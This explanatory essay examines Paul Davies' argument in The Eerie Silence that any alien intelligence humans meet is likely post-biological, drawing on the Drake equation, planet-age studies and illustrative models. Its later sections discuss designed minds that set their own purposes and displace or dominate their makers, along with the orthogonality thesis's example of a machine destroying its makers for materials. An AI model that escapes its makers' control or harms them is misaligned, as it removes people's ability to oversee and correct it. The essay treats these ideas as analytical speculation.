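# Paul Davies' argument in The Eerie Silence that alien intelligence is post-biological

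## What Davies claims, and what the claim depends on

*The Eerie Silence*, a popular science book by the physicist Paul Davies, came out in March 2010, fifty years after astronomers began the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Davies wrote it to explain why they had found nothing and what they might do differently. He argues that intelligence in living bodies is a brief phase, so any alien intelligence that humans encounter will almost certainly be post-biological. A post-biological intelligence began with evolved organisms but now exists in engineered systems.

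Davies is a cosmologist and astrobiologist at Arizona State University. He became chair of the SETI Post-Detection Taskgroup in 2005 and still held the post when he wrote the book. The International Academy of Astronautics had set up the group to consider what people should do if strong evidence of aliens were found. In the World Science Festival's *Meet Paul Davies, The Man Who’ll Greet the Aliens* (2014), he said its members were scientists, media people, a couple of lawyers, a priest and some science fiction writers, and that it had no budget and could only advise. Davies acknowledges in the book's preface that SETI is "speculative to a degree far beyond that of conventional science". Carrigan (2010) quotes the preface at length in *The Eerie Silence*, a review for Physics Today.

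### SETI, the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox

SETI grew out of radio astronomy. In 1959 Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison urged astronomers to search the sky for alien radio signals, and in April 1960 Frank Drake began searching with a 26-metre dish at Green Bank, West Virginia. Davies (2010) describes the usual method in *The eerie silence*, a *Physics World* article that shares the book's title. Astronomers listen to one promising star for about half an hour, on a billion or more narrow channels at once, and use software to pick out any steady signal at a sharply defined frequency. They can succeed only if somebody is transmitting by radio at the right time.

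Drake also wrote down an equation for the number of civilizations there might be to hear:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of communicating civilizations in the galaxy. The seven factors are:

- R*, the rate at which Sun-like stars form in the galaxy
- fp, the fraction of those stars that have planets
- ne, the average number of Earth-like planets in each planetary system
- fl, the fraction of those planets on which life emerges
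- fi, the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves
- fc, the fraction of those on which a civilization able to communicate emerges
- L, the average lifetime of a communicating civilization

Multiplying the first six factors gives the number of new communicating civilizations that appear each year. Multiplying that rate by L, the average time a civilization keeps communicating, gives N, the number in existence at once. If one civilization appears per year, N equals L in years. Drake at first took 1,000 to 10,000 years as a fairly conservative range for L, according to *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025). The historian Steven Dick found that Drake, Carl Sagan and others generally assigned values closer to a million. Humanity is the only data point, and it shows that L can be at least 100 years, as Dick (2003) points out in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*.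 A large L also means that most civilizations are old. If they arise at a steady rate and each lasts a million years, only one in 10,000 is in its first century.

Davies doubts that the equation can determine N. In Physics World, he writes that the values of fl and fi are so uncertain that any "reasonable" number for N is fanciful. In *Paul Davies* (Cooper, 2009), an interview for Astronomy Now, he called the equation "completely meaningless". The book nonetheless contains an estimate of 10,000 civilizations, according to Mullen's (2010) review, also titled *The Eerie Silence*. Davies' post-biological argument concerns what happens to a civilization during L and afterwards, so it does not require a value for N.

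A civilization's minds could continue long after L ends, because L counts only the years in which the civilization communicates. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, proposes replacing L with the time during which instruments on Earth could detect the civilization's technology. If technology grows exponentially at a rate α, that time is (1/α) × ln(Kmax/Kmin), where Kmin and Kmax are the lowest and highest levels of technology that the instruments can detect. When growth is fast, that time can be as short as a few decades.

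The Fermi paradox also starts from long spans of time. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi noted that a spacefaring civilization could spread across the galaxy in far less time than the galaxy has existed. A single expanding civilization could have taken over the Earth long ago. Nobody seems to have come, and the obvious explanation is that nobody is there. Davies lists others: space travel may cost too much or be too dangerous, or civilizations may destroy themselves before they settle other worlds. A further explanation would be that alien minds have no interest in expansion.

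### The case against human-like aliens

Davies' main complaint about SETI is that astronomers have modelled aliens on themselves. His chief example is Sagan's hope that a generous civilization might be beaming messages at Earth. In 2010, astronomers in a civilization 500 light-years away would have seen the Earth of 1510, with farms and the Great Wall of China but no radio. They would have no reason to send messages until Earth's first radio signals reached them 400 years later, and their answer would take another 500 years to arrive.

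Davies finds the same habit in the reliance on radio. *Shoestring theories* (Reisz, 2010) quotes his objection to the premise that aliens "will still be using 1980s technology". He also finds it in the messages that humans have sent. The Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft, launched in 1972 and 1973, carried plaques with drawings of a man and a woman, but Davies writes that "our physical form is probably the least significant thing we can say" (quoted in Mullen). Foust's review for The Space Review, *The Eerie Silence*, quotes Davies' advice to "stop viewing alien motives and activities through human eyes". In practice, that means looking for technosignatures, which are any observable traces of technology, intentional or not.

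The post-biological claim takes this reasoning furthest. An astronomer can drop the assumptions that aliens use radio and are generous, and still picture them with bodies and brains. In Physics World, Davies calls the belief in "flesh-and-blood beings" perhaps the most suspect assumption of all. His argument is somewhat awkward because his evidence that intelligence moves beyond biology is the direction of technology on Earth, which is also a human example.

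### The wording of the claim

Davies thinks it "very likely—in fact inevitable" that biological intelligence is "only a transitory phenomenon". If we ever encounter extraterrestrial intelligence, he thinks it is "overwhelmingly likely to be post-biological in nature". The passage appears in Goodreads' *The Eerie Silence Quotes*.

Davies makes two claims, one that biological intelligence does not last and the other about what humans would find if they encountered alien intelligence. He states them with different degrees of confidence. In a single sentence, he calls the first both very likely and inevitable, though only "very likely" allows for exceptions. In his Physics World article, published the same month as the book, he says only that it is "likely" that biological intelligence is a transitory phase, and he puts no odds on an encounter.

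His later remarks do not settle the matter. In the 2014 interview he spoke of a civilization that "might even be post-biological", which is weaker than either version from 2010. In "Designed Intelligence" (Davies, 2015), a short essay for the website Edge, he told readers to expect a designed intelligence millions of years old, not a creature of flesh and blood.

### What counts as post-biological

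Some writers use "post-biological" more narrowly than Davies does. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on SETI around black holes, restricts it to intelligences on "non-biological, engineered substrates". In 2010 Davies expected engineered information-processing systems to merge with "genetically modified neural networks", and the designed intelligence of his 2015 essay relies on circuitry that grows from modified cells. Such a mind could consist entirely of living tissue and would still count as post-biological, because somebody engineered the system it runs in.

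This definition has a blurred boundary. A gene-edited species remains biological while the editing only adjusts brains that natural selection built. It would cross the boundary if it redesigned its brains from the ground up, but no single edit would mark the change. In 2015 Davies distinguished augmented humans from designed intelligence, and in one of his three possible futures they live alongside it as its inferiors. A cyborg with mechanical limbs is still a biological intelligence if it thinks with a living brain, but not if most of its thinking has moved into its implants. Davies also allows for mixtures. His list of aliens he would like to hear from, which Reisz quotes, includes "super-cyborgs" as a separate entry from both quantum minds and "humble planet-dwelling biological organisms".

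An uploaded mind, a computer copy of an evolved brain, is post-biological because it runs on an engineered system. But it fits Davies' later term "designed intelligence" poorly, because evolution produced the pattern it copies.

A probe sent by living makers is the hardest case to classify. If the probe is a simple instrument, humans would have found a technosignature of a biological civilization. If it can think for itself, they would have met a post-biological intelligence, even though its makers were still alive. Davies' prediction about encounters would then be correct even though his statement that biological intelligence is transitory was false. This case is plausible because machines travel better than organisms, so a thinking probe would be weak evidence about the fate of the species that launched it.

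### The argument in steps

Davies' reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The civilizations that humans could detect are mostly very old compared with ours.
2. Intelligence moves from evolved to designed forms soon after technology appears.
3. Designed minds last.
4. So an intelligence that humans encounter will almost certainly be post-biological.

Other work supports the premise about age. *SETI in 2020* (2021) credits Kipping and colleagues with a rigorous case that any species humans contact will have had technology for far longer than humans have, even if most such species die young. "Soon" in the second premise means soon relative to that age. A handover that took 10,000 years would occupy only one per cent of a million-year history.

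Dick made a similar argument in 2003 and named a 1995 book by Davies among its forerunners. His premises are that alien intelligence could be billions of years old, that technological civilizations last more than a century and probably much longer, and that cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution in the long run. He proposes that most intelligence in the universe may be post-biological, a broader claim than Davies' prediction, which covers only the intelligence that humans might encounter.

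Some simple arithmetic shows how much each premise contributes. Suppose that every technological civilization is detectable for b years while it is biological, that a fraction h of them then hand over to designed minds, and that those minds stay detectable for d years. If civilizations arise at a steady rate, the chance that a randomly detected one is post-biological is

hd / (b + hd)

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 1,000 years and d is a million. If every civilization hands over, the chance is 99.9 per cent. If only one in ten does, it is still about 99 per cent. Davies could therefore drop the word "inevitable" and keep his prediction, provided that civilizations which never hand over soon disappear. If they lasted as long as the designed minds, the chance in the one-in-ten case would fall to about 10 per cent. The claim depends on biological civilizations being short-lived as well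 as on designed minds being durable.

Davies separately claims that such minds may be silent. They might retreat into a cyberspace of their own, as Foust summarizes the idea, or run on small, cold quantum computers that nobody would notice. This claim works against the prediction about encounters, because post-biological minds could make up nearly all the intelligence in the galaxy but hardly any of what telescopes find. If every civilization hands over to designed minds but they are detectable for only 100 years, the formula gives about a 9 per cent chance that an encounter would be with a designed mind, and humans would be far more likely to find the biological stage.

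### Probably nobody to encounter

The prediction begins with "if", and Davies doubts that the condition will ever be met. His verdict, which Guessoum (2010), in *Book Review*, places on pages 207 and 208, is that "we are probably the only intelligent beings in the observable universe". He adds that he would not be very surprised if the solar system held the only life in it. The word "observable" is missing from the version that Reisz quotes, and from the one in the Astrobiology Society's *The Eerie Silence* (2014), a review by Ian Crawford of Birkbeck. Both were writing about the edition with the subtitle *Are We Alone in the Universe?*

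Carrigan remarked in passing that Davies muses that humans are probably alone "even as he discusses post-biological machine intelligence". This raises a fair question about whether Davies can believe both things.

Davies can hold both that we are probably alone and that alien intelligence is post-biological, because the two views concern different parts of the Drake equation. Crawford says Davies bases the first view on the difficulty of getting life from non-life, which is fl, and on the absence of any sign of intelligent activity in the galaxy. Davies also doubts that intelligent species usually discover science, which bears on fc. On page 72, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asks whether science would ever have emerged if an asteroid had destroyed Paris in 1300, and says he has never heard a convincing argument that it would. Hanson disagrees, and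 says most economic historians would put the chance of high technology within the following ten thousand years well above 10 per cent. The post-biological claim applies only once a technological civilization exists. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) stresses that the equation counts humanity too, so N is 1 if fl is close to zero, but that low figure doesn't determine what a second civilization would be like.

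The Fermi paradox connects the two views. An empty sky is good evidence of an empty galaxy only if any inhabitants would have shown themselves, so the more seriously Davies takes the possibility of silent minds, the less the silence supports the conclusion that humans are alone. It is hard to tell how much he relies on the paradox. He agreed when Cooper suggested that he did not put much credence in it, but his reasons concerned radio messages, not colonization. The difficulty of starting life remains a reason to think humans are alone, whatever designed minds do.

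If the verdict is right, the prediction about encounters will never be tested. The general statement still applies to one case, humanity, as a forecast that designed minds will succeed human ones.

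## Why an old civilization would probably not be biological

Davies is confident about intelligence elsewhere largely because the galaxy is much older than the Earth. In April 2010 he told Big Think that the galaxy is a little over 13 billion years old and the Earth only 4½ billion. The first stars lacked the carbon and oxygen that life needs, but they made these elements and scattered them when they exploded. Stars and planets therefore existed long before the Earth.

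In Physics World, Davies says that, without a reason to think otherwise, one should assume that civilizations have emerged at a roughly uniform rate over many billions of years. From this he guesses that aliens might have passed through the solar system billions of years ago. He then says that a rising rate seems more realistic, which moves the date to tens or hundreds of millions of years ago. A visit in the last few thousand years would be an extraordinary coincidence. By the same reasoning, so would a second civilization that started within a few thousand years of ours.

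If another civilization exists now, it probably started millions of years before ours. Davies can already foresee designed minds on Earth after a few thousand years of civilization, so he expects a civilization millions of years old to have developed them long ago.

### The head start

Estimates of planet ages support the first part of this reasoning. *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe* estimates that Earth-like planets are on average 1.8 billion years older than Earth, give or take 0.9 billion, and that about 74 per cent are older. *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation* (2015) concludes that the solar system formed after 80 per cent of the Earth-like planets that now exist. Legassick (2015), in *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way*, modelled Sun-like stars and excluded those with too few heavy elements,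 too little time for complex life, or supernovae close enough to destroy it. About 77 per cent of the remaining systems were older than the Sun, by 3.13 billion years on average.

A civilization on an older planet is likely to have arisen before ours only if intelligence evolves there about as fast as it did here. Assuming it does, *Evolution of galaxy habitability* (2016) estimates that the median age of civilizations is about 3.5 billion years. Humans could have come before most of the civilizations the galaxy will ever produce only if intelligence typically takes more than 8 billion years to appear, or if fewer than one suitable planet in a billion produces it.

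None of this shows that the old civilizations still exist. *Dust to Dust* (2026) imagines an alien who visits Earth at a random point in its history. Humans have broadcast by radio for about 100 years and farmed for about 10,000, so the visitor would almost certainly miss both. Civilizations that lasted only a few centuries would nearly always miss each other too.

Davies' argument therefore depends on civilizations lasting. He writes that he sees "no reason why" an established civilization should not endure for "millions or tens of millions of years or more". Athenarium's review of the book, *A lonely planet*, quotes the first phrase. Goodreads quotes the rest of the sentence without its opening, which makes Davies appear to believe the opposite. The full sentence is still a weak premise, because seeing no reason to rule out a long life is not a reason to expect one.

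### Why survivors tend to be old

A statistical effect partly supports Davies' argument. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, compare civilizations to trees in an old forest. Trees that reach 1,000 years might be one per cent of all the trees that ever grow but ten per cent of those standing on any given day, because they stand for so long. They assumed that most intelligences die young, and that the chance of detecting one is proportional to its lifetime. Under these assumptions, detected intelligences are on average twice as old as the whole population. The first one that humans detect will probably be older than humanity, provided that the average lifetime could plausibly be more than about 2.7 times humanity's present technological age.

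If that age is a century, the average lifetime only has to be able to exceed 270 years. But a civilization that has had radio for 200 years would count as older than ours and could easily still be biological. In the astronomers' conservative example, which puts humanity in the middle of the age range, million-year-old intelligences are practically non-existent. Davies needs other civilizations to be millions of years older than ours, so he has to assume that some last that long.

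Even the modest lead can disappear if long-lasting signals are rare enough. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) considered signals that take energy to maintain, which makes long-lasting ones rarer. They made the frequency of signals that last L years proportional to L^−α, where α is unknown and a larger value means fewer long-lived signals. When α is 1, a detected signal is likely to be very long-lived. When α is above about 2, short-lived signals are so common that they make up most detections. When α is 3, a detected signal has a 95 per cent chance of lasting less than 20 years.

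Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2010), a review of Davies' book, gives another reason to expect an old sender. If civilizations typically lasted less than a century, there would never be two in the galaxy at once, so any signal must come from a much older one. This argument holds only if civilizations rarely arise. If one appeared every year and each lasted a century, about 100 would exist at any time, none more than a century old.

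### A calculation

Adding the civilizations that never hand over to the earlier formula shows how much depends on survival. The calculation is again an illustration and not Davies' own. Suppose that a share p of civilizations hand over to designed minds after B years, and that those minds then last M years. The others stay biological and last N years, where N is a lifetime and not the number in the Drake equation. If civilizations form at a steady rate, the number in any stage is proportional to the length of that stage. The post-biological share of civilizations alive now is therefore

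pM / (p(B + M) + (1 − p)N)

The top line counts civilizations that have already handed over to machines. The bottom line also includes those that will hand over later and those that never will. The table shows three cases in which one civilization in ten hands over after 1,000 years.

| Designed minds last (M) | Other civilizations last (N) | Post-biological share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million years | 10,000 years | 99.1% |
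| 10,000 years | 10,000 years | 9.9% |
| 10 million years | 10 million years | 10% |

The handover is equally common in all three cases, but the share of designed minds ranges from about 10 to 99 per cent. Designed minds dominate only when they last far longer than the civilizations that never produce them. If one civilization in ten produces designed minds (p) and those that never do last 10,000 years (N), designed minds must last more than 91,000 years to be in the majority.

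Even if handovers are rare, post-biological civilizations can be common if they last much longer than biological ones. In the first case, they would still make up half of living civilizations if p fell from one in ten to one in a thousand. How soon the handover happens matters even less. According to an article from Caltech, humans will probably build thinking machines within two centuries of inventing radio, which would make B much shorter than 1,000 years. But even if B were 100,000 years, the post-biological share in the first case would fall only to 98.1 per cent.

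Assuming a steady rate is also fairly safe here, although Balbi and Grimaldi question it because the galaxy's habitability has changed over time, and Davies thinks a rising rate is more realistic. If nothing lasts more than about 10 million years, only the rate over roughly the last 10 million years affects the share, and a rate that varies over billions of years would change little in that time.

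It is hard to explain why designed minds should outlast biological ones. An essay in Scientific American suggests that electronic intelligences would need neither liquid water nor an atmosphere and might prefer to live in deep space. They could then survive the loss of a planet, but so might biological beings that learned to live away from their home world. Biological beings could also last by recovering from disasters. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) points out that most treatments of longevity assume unbroken technological activity. A species that rebuilt its technology after each collapse could accumulate a large N even if each technological period was short.

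### Dick's postbiological universe

Dick had already made a similar rough estimate in 2003. He reasoned that biological civilizations last about a thousand years before machines succeed them, and that the machines have existed for about a billion years, so only one civilization in a million is biological. The formula gives the same answer if machines succeed every biological civilization, B is 1,000 years and M is a billion years.

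Dick used astronomy to estimate how old alien intelligence could be. He took the first Sun-like stars to have formed about 12.5 billion years ago and allowed five billion years for intelligence to evolve, as on Earth. The first intelligence in the universe could then be 7.5 billion years old, and the first in our galaxy four to five billion. Based on other astronomers' estimates, he put the maximum age of alien intelligence at 1.7 to 8 billion years.

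It is uncertain whether any civilization reaches that age. Dick notes that an impact large enough to bring down civilization may happen every 300,000 years, and that mass extinctions come tens of millions of years apart. If civilizations cannot overcome such catastrophes, he puts their lifetime at between 100 years and tens of millions of years. They could last for billions only if they learned to prevent the disasters or settled self-sufficiently in space. His figure of one in a million depends on this optimistic case, though if machines lasted 10 million years, the biological share would still be only one in 10,000. A bigger problem is that biological civilizations could also survive by preventing disasters or settling in space, and his estimate does not count any that do so without handing over to machines.

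Dick closes this gap with his Intelligence Principle. Under this principle, cultures change mainly because their members try to know more and think better, and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". A society that can raise its intelligence, whether by genetic engineering, biotechnology or AI, will do so or put itself at risk by refusing. Since Dick thinks biological brains limit what genetic engineering can achieve, he expects AI to overtake it eventually. In his timetable, civilizations less than 100 years into the computer age are biological, those between 100 and 1,000 years are mixtures of human and machine, and those past 1,000 years are almost certainly post-biological.

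If the principle is true, p is close to 1 and the lifetime of civilizations that never hand over hardly matters. But Dick admits that no robust theory of cultural evolution exists and that he is extrapolating current trends. The principle is most convincing where societies compete, because a society that refuses to improve its intelligence may lose to one that improves its own. A civilization under a single government would have no such rival at home and might be able to refuse for a very long time. Dick replies that such restraint may weaken over the long term, which is plausible over a million years but still a guess about politics.

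Besides Davies, Dick lists Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway in 1966 and the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak in 1998 among those who had raised the possibility before him, but he says that nobody had followed it to its logical conclusion. MacGowan and Ordway argued that a biological society which builds highly intelligent automata must accept their control. Sagan and Iosif Shklovskii's much more famous book, published the same year, overshadowed theirs. Davies' 2010 claim therefore belongs to a line of thought more than forty years old, to which he had already contributed.

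### Simulating the Drake equation

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, ran two linked versions of the Drake equation 100,000 times, one for biological intelligence and one for artificial. He drew the value of each unknown at random from a wide range, such as 1 to 100 for the number of stars formed a year and 0.001 to 1 for the chance that life leads to intelligence. The chance that an intelligent species learns to communicate between the stars ranged from 0.01 to 1. The chance that it creates an AI able to do so ranged from 0.0001 to 1, because he treated making the AI as an extra step of the same difficulty.

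De Visscher then tried three sets of lifetimes. The last three columns of the table give the chance that biological intelligence, AI or neither dominates the Milky Way.

| Median biological lifetime | Median AI lifetime | Biological | AI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 million years | 15.7% | 48.2% | 36.1% |
| 1 million years | 1 million years | 29.1% | 48.0% | 22.9% |
| 1,000 years | 100 million years | 3.4% | 75.0% | 21.6% |

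AI comes out ahead in all three cases, largely because of how De Visscher defines dominance. He counts the galaxy as AI-dominated whenever the equation gives more than one AI, however many biological intelligences there are. When lifetimes are equal, the median number of biological intelligences is 68 and the median number of AIs is 0.7, yet AI still "dominates" in 48 per cent of runs. For the observable universe, AI dominates in more than 99 per cent of runs in all three cases, because a single AI anywhere is enough.

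He justifies the rule by arguing that AI would spread through space orders of magnitude faster than its makers. If so, one AI could occupy most of the galaxy and would be the intelligence humans were most likely to meet. Without that assumption, the equal-lifetime run supports the opposite conclusion, because a civilization picked at random would usually be biological.

In a further run, De Visscher made life extremely unlikely to start, an assumption closer to Davies' own doubts about the origin of life. The galaxy was then empty in about 95 per cent of cases, dominated by AI in 3.5 per cent and by biological intelligence in 1.5 per cent. This result still supports Davies' conditional claim that if we find alien intelligence, it will probably be post-biological. But odds of about seven to three fall well short of "overwhelmingly likely", and they also depend on the counting rule.

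### Old but briefly detectable

A long life increases the chance of an encounter only if humans can detect the civilization for much of it. The window for detecting it shrinks as its technology grows faster, and Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, estimates by how much. He assumes that a technology improves a millionfold between the time it becomes detectable across space and the time it becomes obsolete. The window is then:

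- about 2,000 years if technology doubles in capability every 100 years
- about 500 years if it doubles every 25 years
- about 100 years if it doubles every 5 years
- about 20 years or less if it doubles every year or faster, as he expects of post-biological civilizations

Searches would therefore mostly find biological civilizations. If every civilization were detectable for 500 years before it handed over to designed minds and for 20 years afterwards, only about 4 per cent of detections would be of designed minds, even if those minds lived for a billion years.

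Garrett's model is least convincing over the very long periods Davies has in mind. Nothing can double every year for a million years, so growth must level off. If it levels off while the civilization's technology is still detectable, the civilization could remain detectable for as long as it exists. Garrett (2026) accepts that civilizations may choose to stop growing, that physics limits their use of energy, and that old beacons and very large structures may outlive their builders. Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, show that a technosignature's lifespan is almost entirely separable from the age of the civilization behind it. The oldest signal could therefore come from a biological species that built one very durable transmitter.

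### The only known case

All of these estimates are based on a single civilization. Davies himself raises this objection about the origin of life, for which, as Athenarium quotes him, we have only "a sample of one". Life's early appearance on Earth doesn't show that it starts easily, because if it had started much later, intelligent observers might not have had time to evolve before the Sun became a red giant. Such observers would therefore tend to find an early start in their own past however rare life was. Davies rejects estimates of the number of civilizations because of this ignorance about life's origin.

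The post-biological share avoids part of this problem. A low chance of life reduces the numbers of biological and post-biological civilizations by the same factor, so it cancels out of the formula. The share of civilizations that hand over and the lifetimes remain, and for these humans have less than a sample of one. Kipping and colleagues point out that we don't know the full lifetime of our own civilization, only that it exceeds its present age. Humanity has not completed a handover either, so we can't learn from its history how often handovers happen or how long designed minds survive. Any species that asks these questions while it is still biological will lack the same evidence.

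*The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) calls humanity an "essential and misleading data point", an objection that weakens some parts of Davies' argument more than others. Astronomers can estimate the ages of planets from many stars, so the argument for a head start relies on Earth only for the time that intelligence takes to evolve. The direction of human technology gives some support to the expectation of a handover to designed minds. But Davies' conclusion depends most on designed minds outlasting biological civilizations, which nobody has ever observed.

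## How biological minds would hand over to designed ones

Davies expects the handover from biological to designed minds to begin with the merger of machines and modified neural networks that he foresaw in 2010. In Physics World, he predicts that the resulting "thinking systems" will far surpass human intellect. In chapter 8 of the book, he describes a machine intelligence, which he calls an ATS, that redesigns itself and sets its own purposes. According to Kenyon Review's *level up* (2010), a reader's account of the book, he expects our descendants to become post-biological like the aliens, provided we don't kill ourselves first.

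A machine might have only one of the two abilities of an auto-teleological super-system (ATS). It could redesign itself to think faster while its makers still decided what it was for. They would lose control only if it also chose its own purposes, so better machines don't by themselves amount to a handover.

### The loss of the self

On page 162, in a passage Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, Davies writes that the change leaves him "curiously depressed, nostalgic-in-advance for the personal identity" that humans have. He sees no good reason for our successors to have a personal identity in the same way. Computers can link up, share tasks and pool resources "without much protest". A powerful network with no sense of self could therefore redesign itself, merge with other systems and grow without fear, which Davies thinks would give it an enormous advantage over human intelligence. A mind that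 cared about its identity might refuse a useful change because it would no longer be the same mind afterwards.

Hanson agrees that our descendants will have little reluctance to change. He expects them to let others inspect their internals, to swap whole key modules, and often to merge into new creatures with memories of several pasts. But he thinks they could do all this and still cherish a sense of self, because people can love who they are while expecting to become different. This is a good answer to the claim that identity must hinder change. It also suggests that merging would reduce the number of selves, but that a merged creature could still have an identity of its own.

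The philosopher Susan Schneider supports Davies' view that a sense of self slows change, but she also gives a reason why some designed minds would keep one anyway. She considers minds that engineers model on the brains of their own species, including uploads. Such a mind might make only small improvements to itself, for fear that a fundamental change would end its existence. Schneider spoke at a symposium on post-biological intelligence that Davies chaired with the astronomer Martin Rees in September 2015, and her paper appears in the SETI Institute's *The True Nature of Aliens*.

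Schneider also borrows a point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that counts against Davies. Almost any goal gives a mind a reason to keep that goal, because a future version with other goals would not pursue it. A network with no sense of self would still risk losing its goals when it redesigned itself, so it would have a reason to be careful too.

### Designed intelligence

In his 2015 essay for Edge, Davies objected that the words "artificial" and "machine" suggest metal robots and digital computers rather than living things. He found the idea of a metallic contraption with legal rights chilling and absurd. He expected AI engineers to instead grow neural circuits from genetically modified cells, and the circuits to assemble themselves into networks. The word "designed" fits such a mind as well as an electronic one, because it describes the mind's origin and not its material.

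Humans would be the first designers, but smarter designed systems would "very soon" replace them and set off runaway growth in complexity. These systems would connect to each other far more directly than human brains, which exchange information only through channels such as speech. In 2015 Davies argued that these direct connections would abolish individual selves. In 2010 he had argued instead that a network would do better without a self.

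The word "runaway" suggests that each generation of designers produces the next one faster. If the first redesign took ten years and each later one took half as long as the one before, all of them together would take less than 20 years. If each redesign were harder and took twice as long as the last, the first ten would take about 10,000 years. Even that is short compared with the age of an old civilization, so Davies' claim requires only that improvement continue until designed minds are well ahead of their makers, whether or not it speeds up.

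Davies thinks that only ethical barriers stand in the way of using the same technology on human brains, though the technical ones are also large. He then describes three possible futures:

- Humans decide against enhancing themselves on ethical grounds and agree to let designed intelligence take the lead.
- Humans modify their brains and bodies, then hand the management of their enhancement to designed intelligence. They become superhuman but remain inferior to it.
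- Designed intelligence and augmented human intelligence eventually merge.

Biological intelligence survives in the first future, and an enhanced form of it survives in the second. These futures fit Davies' claim that biological intelligence is transitory only if he means that it is transitory as the leading form of intelligence. His symposium paper supports that reading. He wrote there that flesh-and-blood beings were most unlikely to "dominate" a ten-million-year-old civilization, which leaves room for them to exist in it. All three futures end with designed intelligence in the lead or merged with humans. Davies does not include one in which humans decide not to build it, or build it and stay in charge.

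### The case for machines

Seth Shostak, the SETI astronomer, gave the symposium a more detailed argument for the handover. He assumed that engineers would build a machine with general intelligence in this century or the next, and said the exact date hardly mattered for SETI. If humans are typical, a society builds such machines within a few centuries of inventing radio. Augmented brains cannot improve as fast because the machines design their own improvements. The machines can also repair themselves and so last indefinitely. Shostak concluded that they become the dominant intelligence in any society that has advanced even slightly beyond sending its first signals into space.

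Schneider's paper gives reasons why brains would fall behind computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, roughly ten million times slower than a microprocessor. Human attention can handle only about seven items at once. The size of the skull and the body's energy supply limit the number of neurons, while a computer can fill a building. She therefore expects most advanced alien minds to run on silicon or something better. Davies, in the same year, expected engineers to grow them from cells. A mind made of living neurons would keep some of the limits she lists, although engineers could make it much larger than a human brain.

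Self-repair is a weaker reason to expect designed minds to last. A machine that replaces its worn parts can still lose a war or destroy itself with a bad redesign. Species also outlive their members by reproducing, so indefinite repair gives a machine no obvious advantage over a whole biological civilization.

AI developed quickly after the symposium. Shostak's paper in the SETI Institute collection repeats an AI entrepreneur's remark that engineers could build a machine excellent at one narrow task or mediocre at many. By late 2026 this was out of date, because a single AI system could write software, prove difficult theorems and answer expert questions in many fields. Shostak also reported that AI researchers expected machines to equal human thinking by mid-century, a forecast that now looks cautious.

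Today's AI systems are software on digital chips, the kind of machine Davies wanted people to stop picturing in 2015, and were not grown from modified cells. So far he has been right that designed intelligence would advance fast but wrong about what it would be made of. Engineers already use AI to help develop newer AI, a partial form of the process he described. But people still decide which systems to build and what to train them for, so no auto-teleological super-system (ATS) exists yet.

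### Editing genes instead

The chemist Steven Benner proposed at the symposium that a species could take charge of its own evolution without building a successor. In Darwinian evolution, mutations arise at random, regardless of what the organism needs. Most that have an effect are harmful, so a species can adapt only if many of its offspring die. An intelligent species could avoid these deaths by editing the genes it passes on. It could remove mutations that cause diseases such as haemophilia and, if it could predict future conditions, add genes that its descendants would need. Benner thought humans were perhaps a scientific generation away from the first step.

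Davies expects any aliens who reach Earth to have already redesigned themselves. At the least, they would have changed their biochemistry to suit the journey, because DNA like ours would not withstand it. If he is right, a visitor could be biological and still differ greatly from anything natural selection produced.

Benner's species would also be hard to classify. A NASA committee defined life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, and a species that edited all its genes could lose that capability and so no longer count as alive. Benner says we would simply change the definition. The species would still not be post-biological unless it also redesigned its brain from the ground up.

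Gene editing is slow, because a change to inherited genes takes effect only in the next generation. A species with 25-year generations would have 40,000 chances to edit itself in a million years. That is plenty of time to become far more intelligent than humans, but a machine could revise itself much more often. Benner's route is therefore a real alternative for a species without machine competitors, but Shostak's point that living brains cannot keep pace applies to a species that has them.

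Chrisantha Fernando of Google DeepMind suggested nearly the opposite of Benner's proposal. He wanted to move natural selection into computers, where programs would copy themselves with variations and the more successful ones would spread. Engineers already do this on a small scale when they test thousands of simulated wing designs and breed new ones from the best. Minds that evolved this way would run in engineered systems, but nobody would have designed them in detail. They could share some of the competitiveness of evolved organisms, which makes it harder to assume a peaceful handover.

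### Is the handover inevitable?

Shostak and Davies both expect the more intelligent party to become dominant. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Schneider quotes, casts doubt on that expectation. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine might aim to serve its makers, and Schneider notes that it might even put their survival before its own. It might also aim to make paper clips and destroy its makers for the materials. A species that learned to choose its machines' goals reliably could keep control of minds much more intelligent than its own.

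A species could also refuse to build such machines. The best argument that it would eventually give in is that every generation would have to refuse, since a single handover would be enough. If the chance of a handover were one per cent in each century, the species would have about a 37 per cent chance of still being in charge after 10,000 years, and about one chance in 23,000 after 100,000 years. On that assumption, Davies would be nearly right to call the handover "inevitable".

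The result changes if refusal becomes easier with practice. If the chance of a handover in a given century starts at one per cent and halves every century, the species has about a 98 per cent chance of never handing over. A society might manage this if it had a stable government and kept close control of computing. Dick would expect the pressure to hand over to continue, in line with his Intelligence Principle. Nobody knows which pattern is more realistic for a society thousands of years old.

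Biological and designed minds might also coexist. Davies notes on page 59 that different microbes can compete in the same space for many of the same resources without one ever eliminating the other. Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, takes this to mean that our descendants may not have to adopt new ways of living just because others do. The comparison is limited because an ATS, unlike a microbe, might redesign itself to take over its rival's food supply. But machines that don't need air or liquid water would have less reason to fight over a planet.

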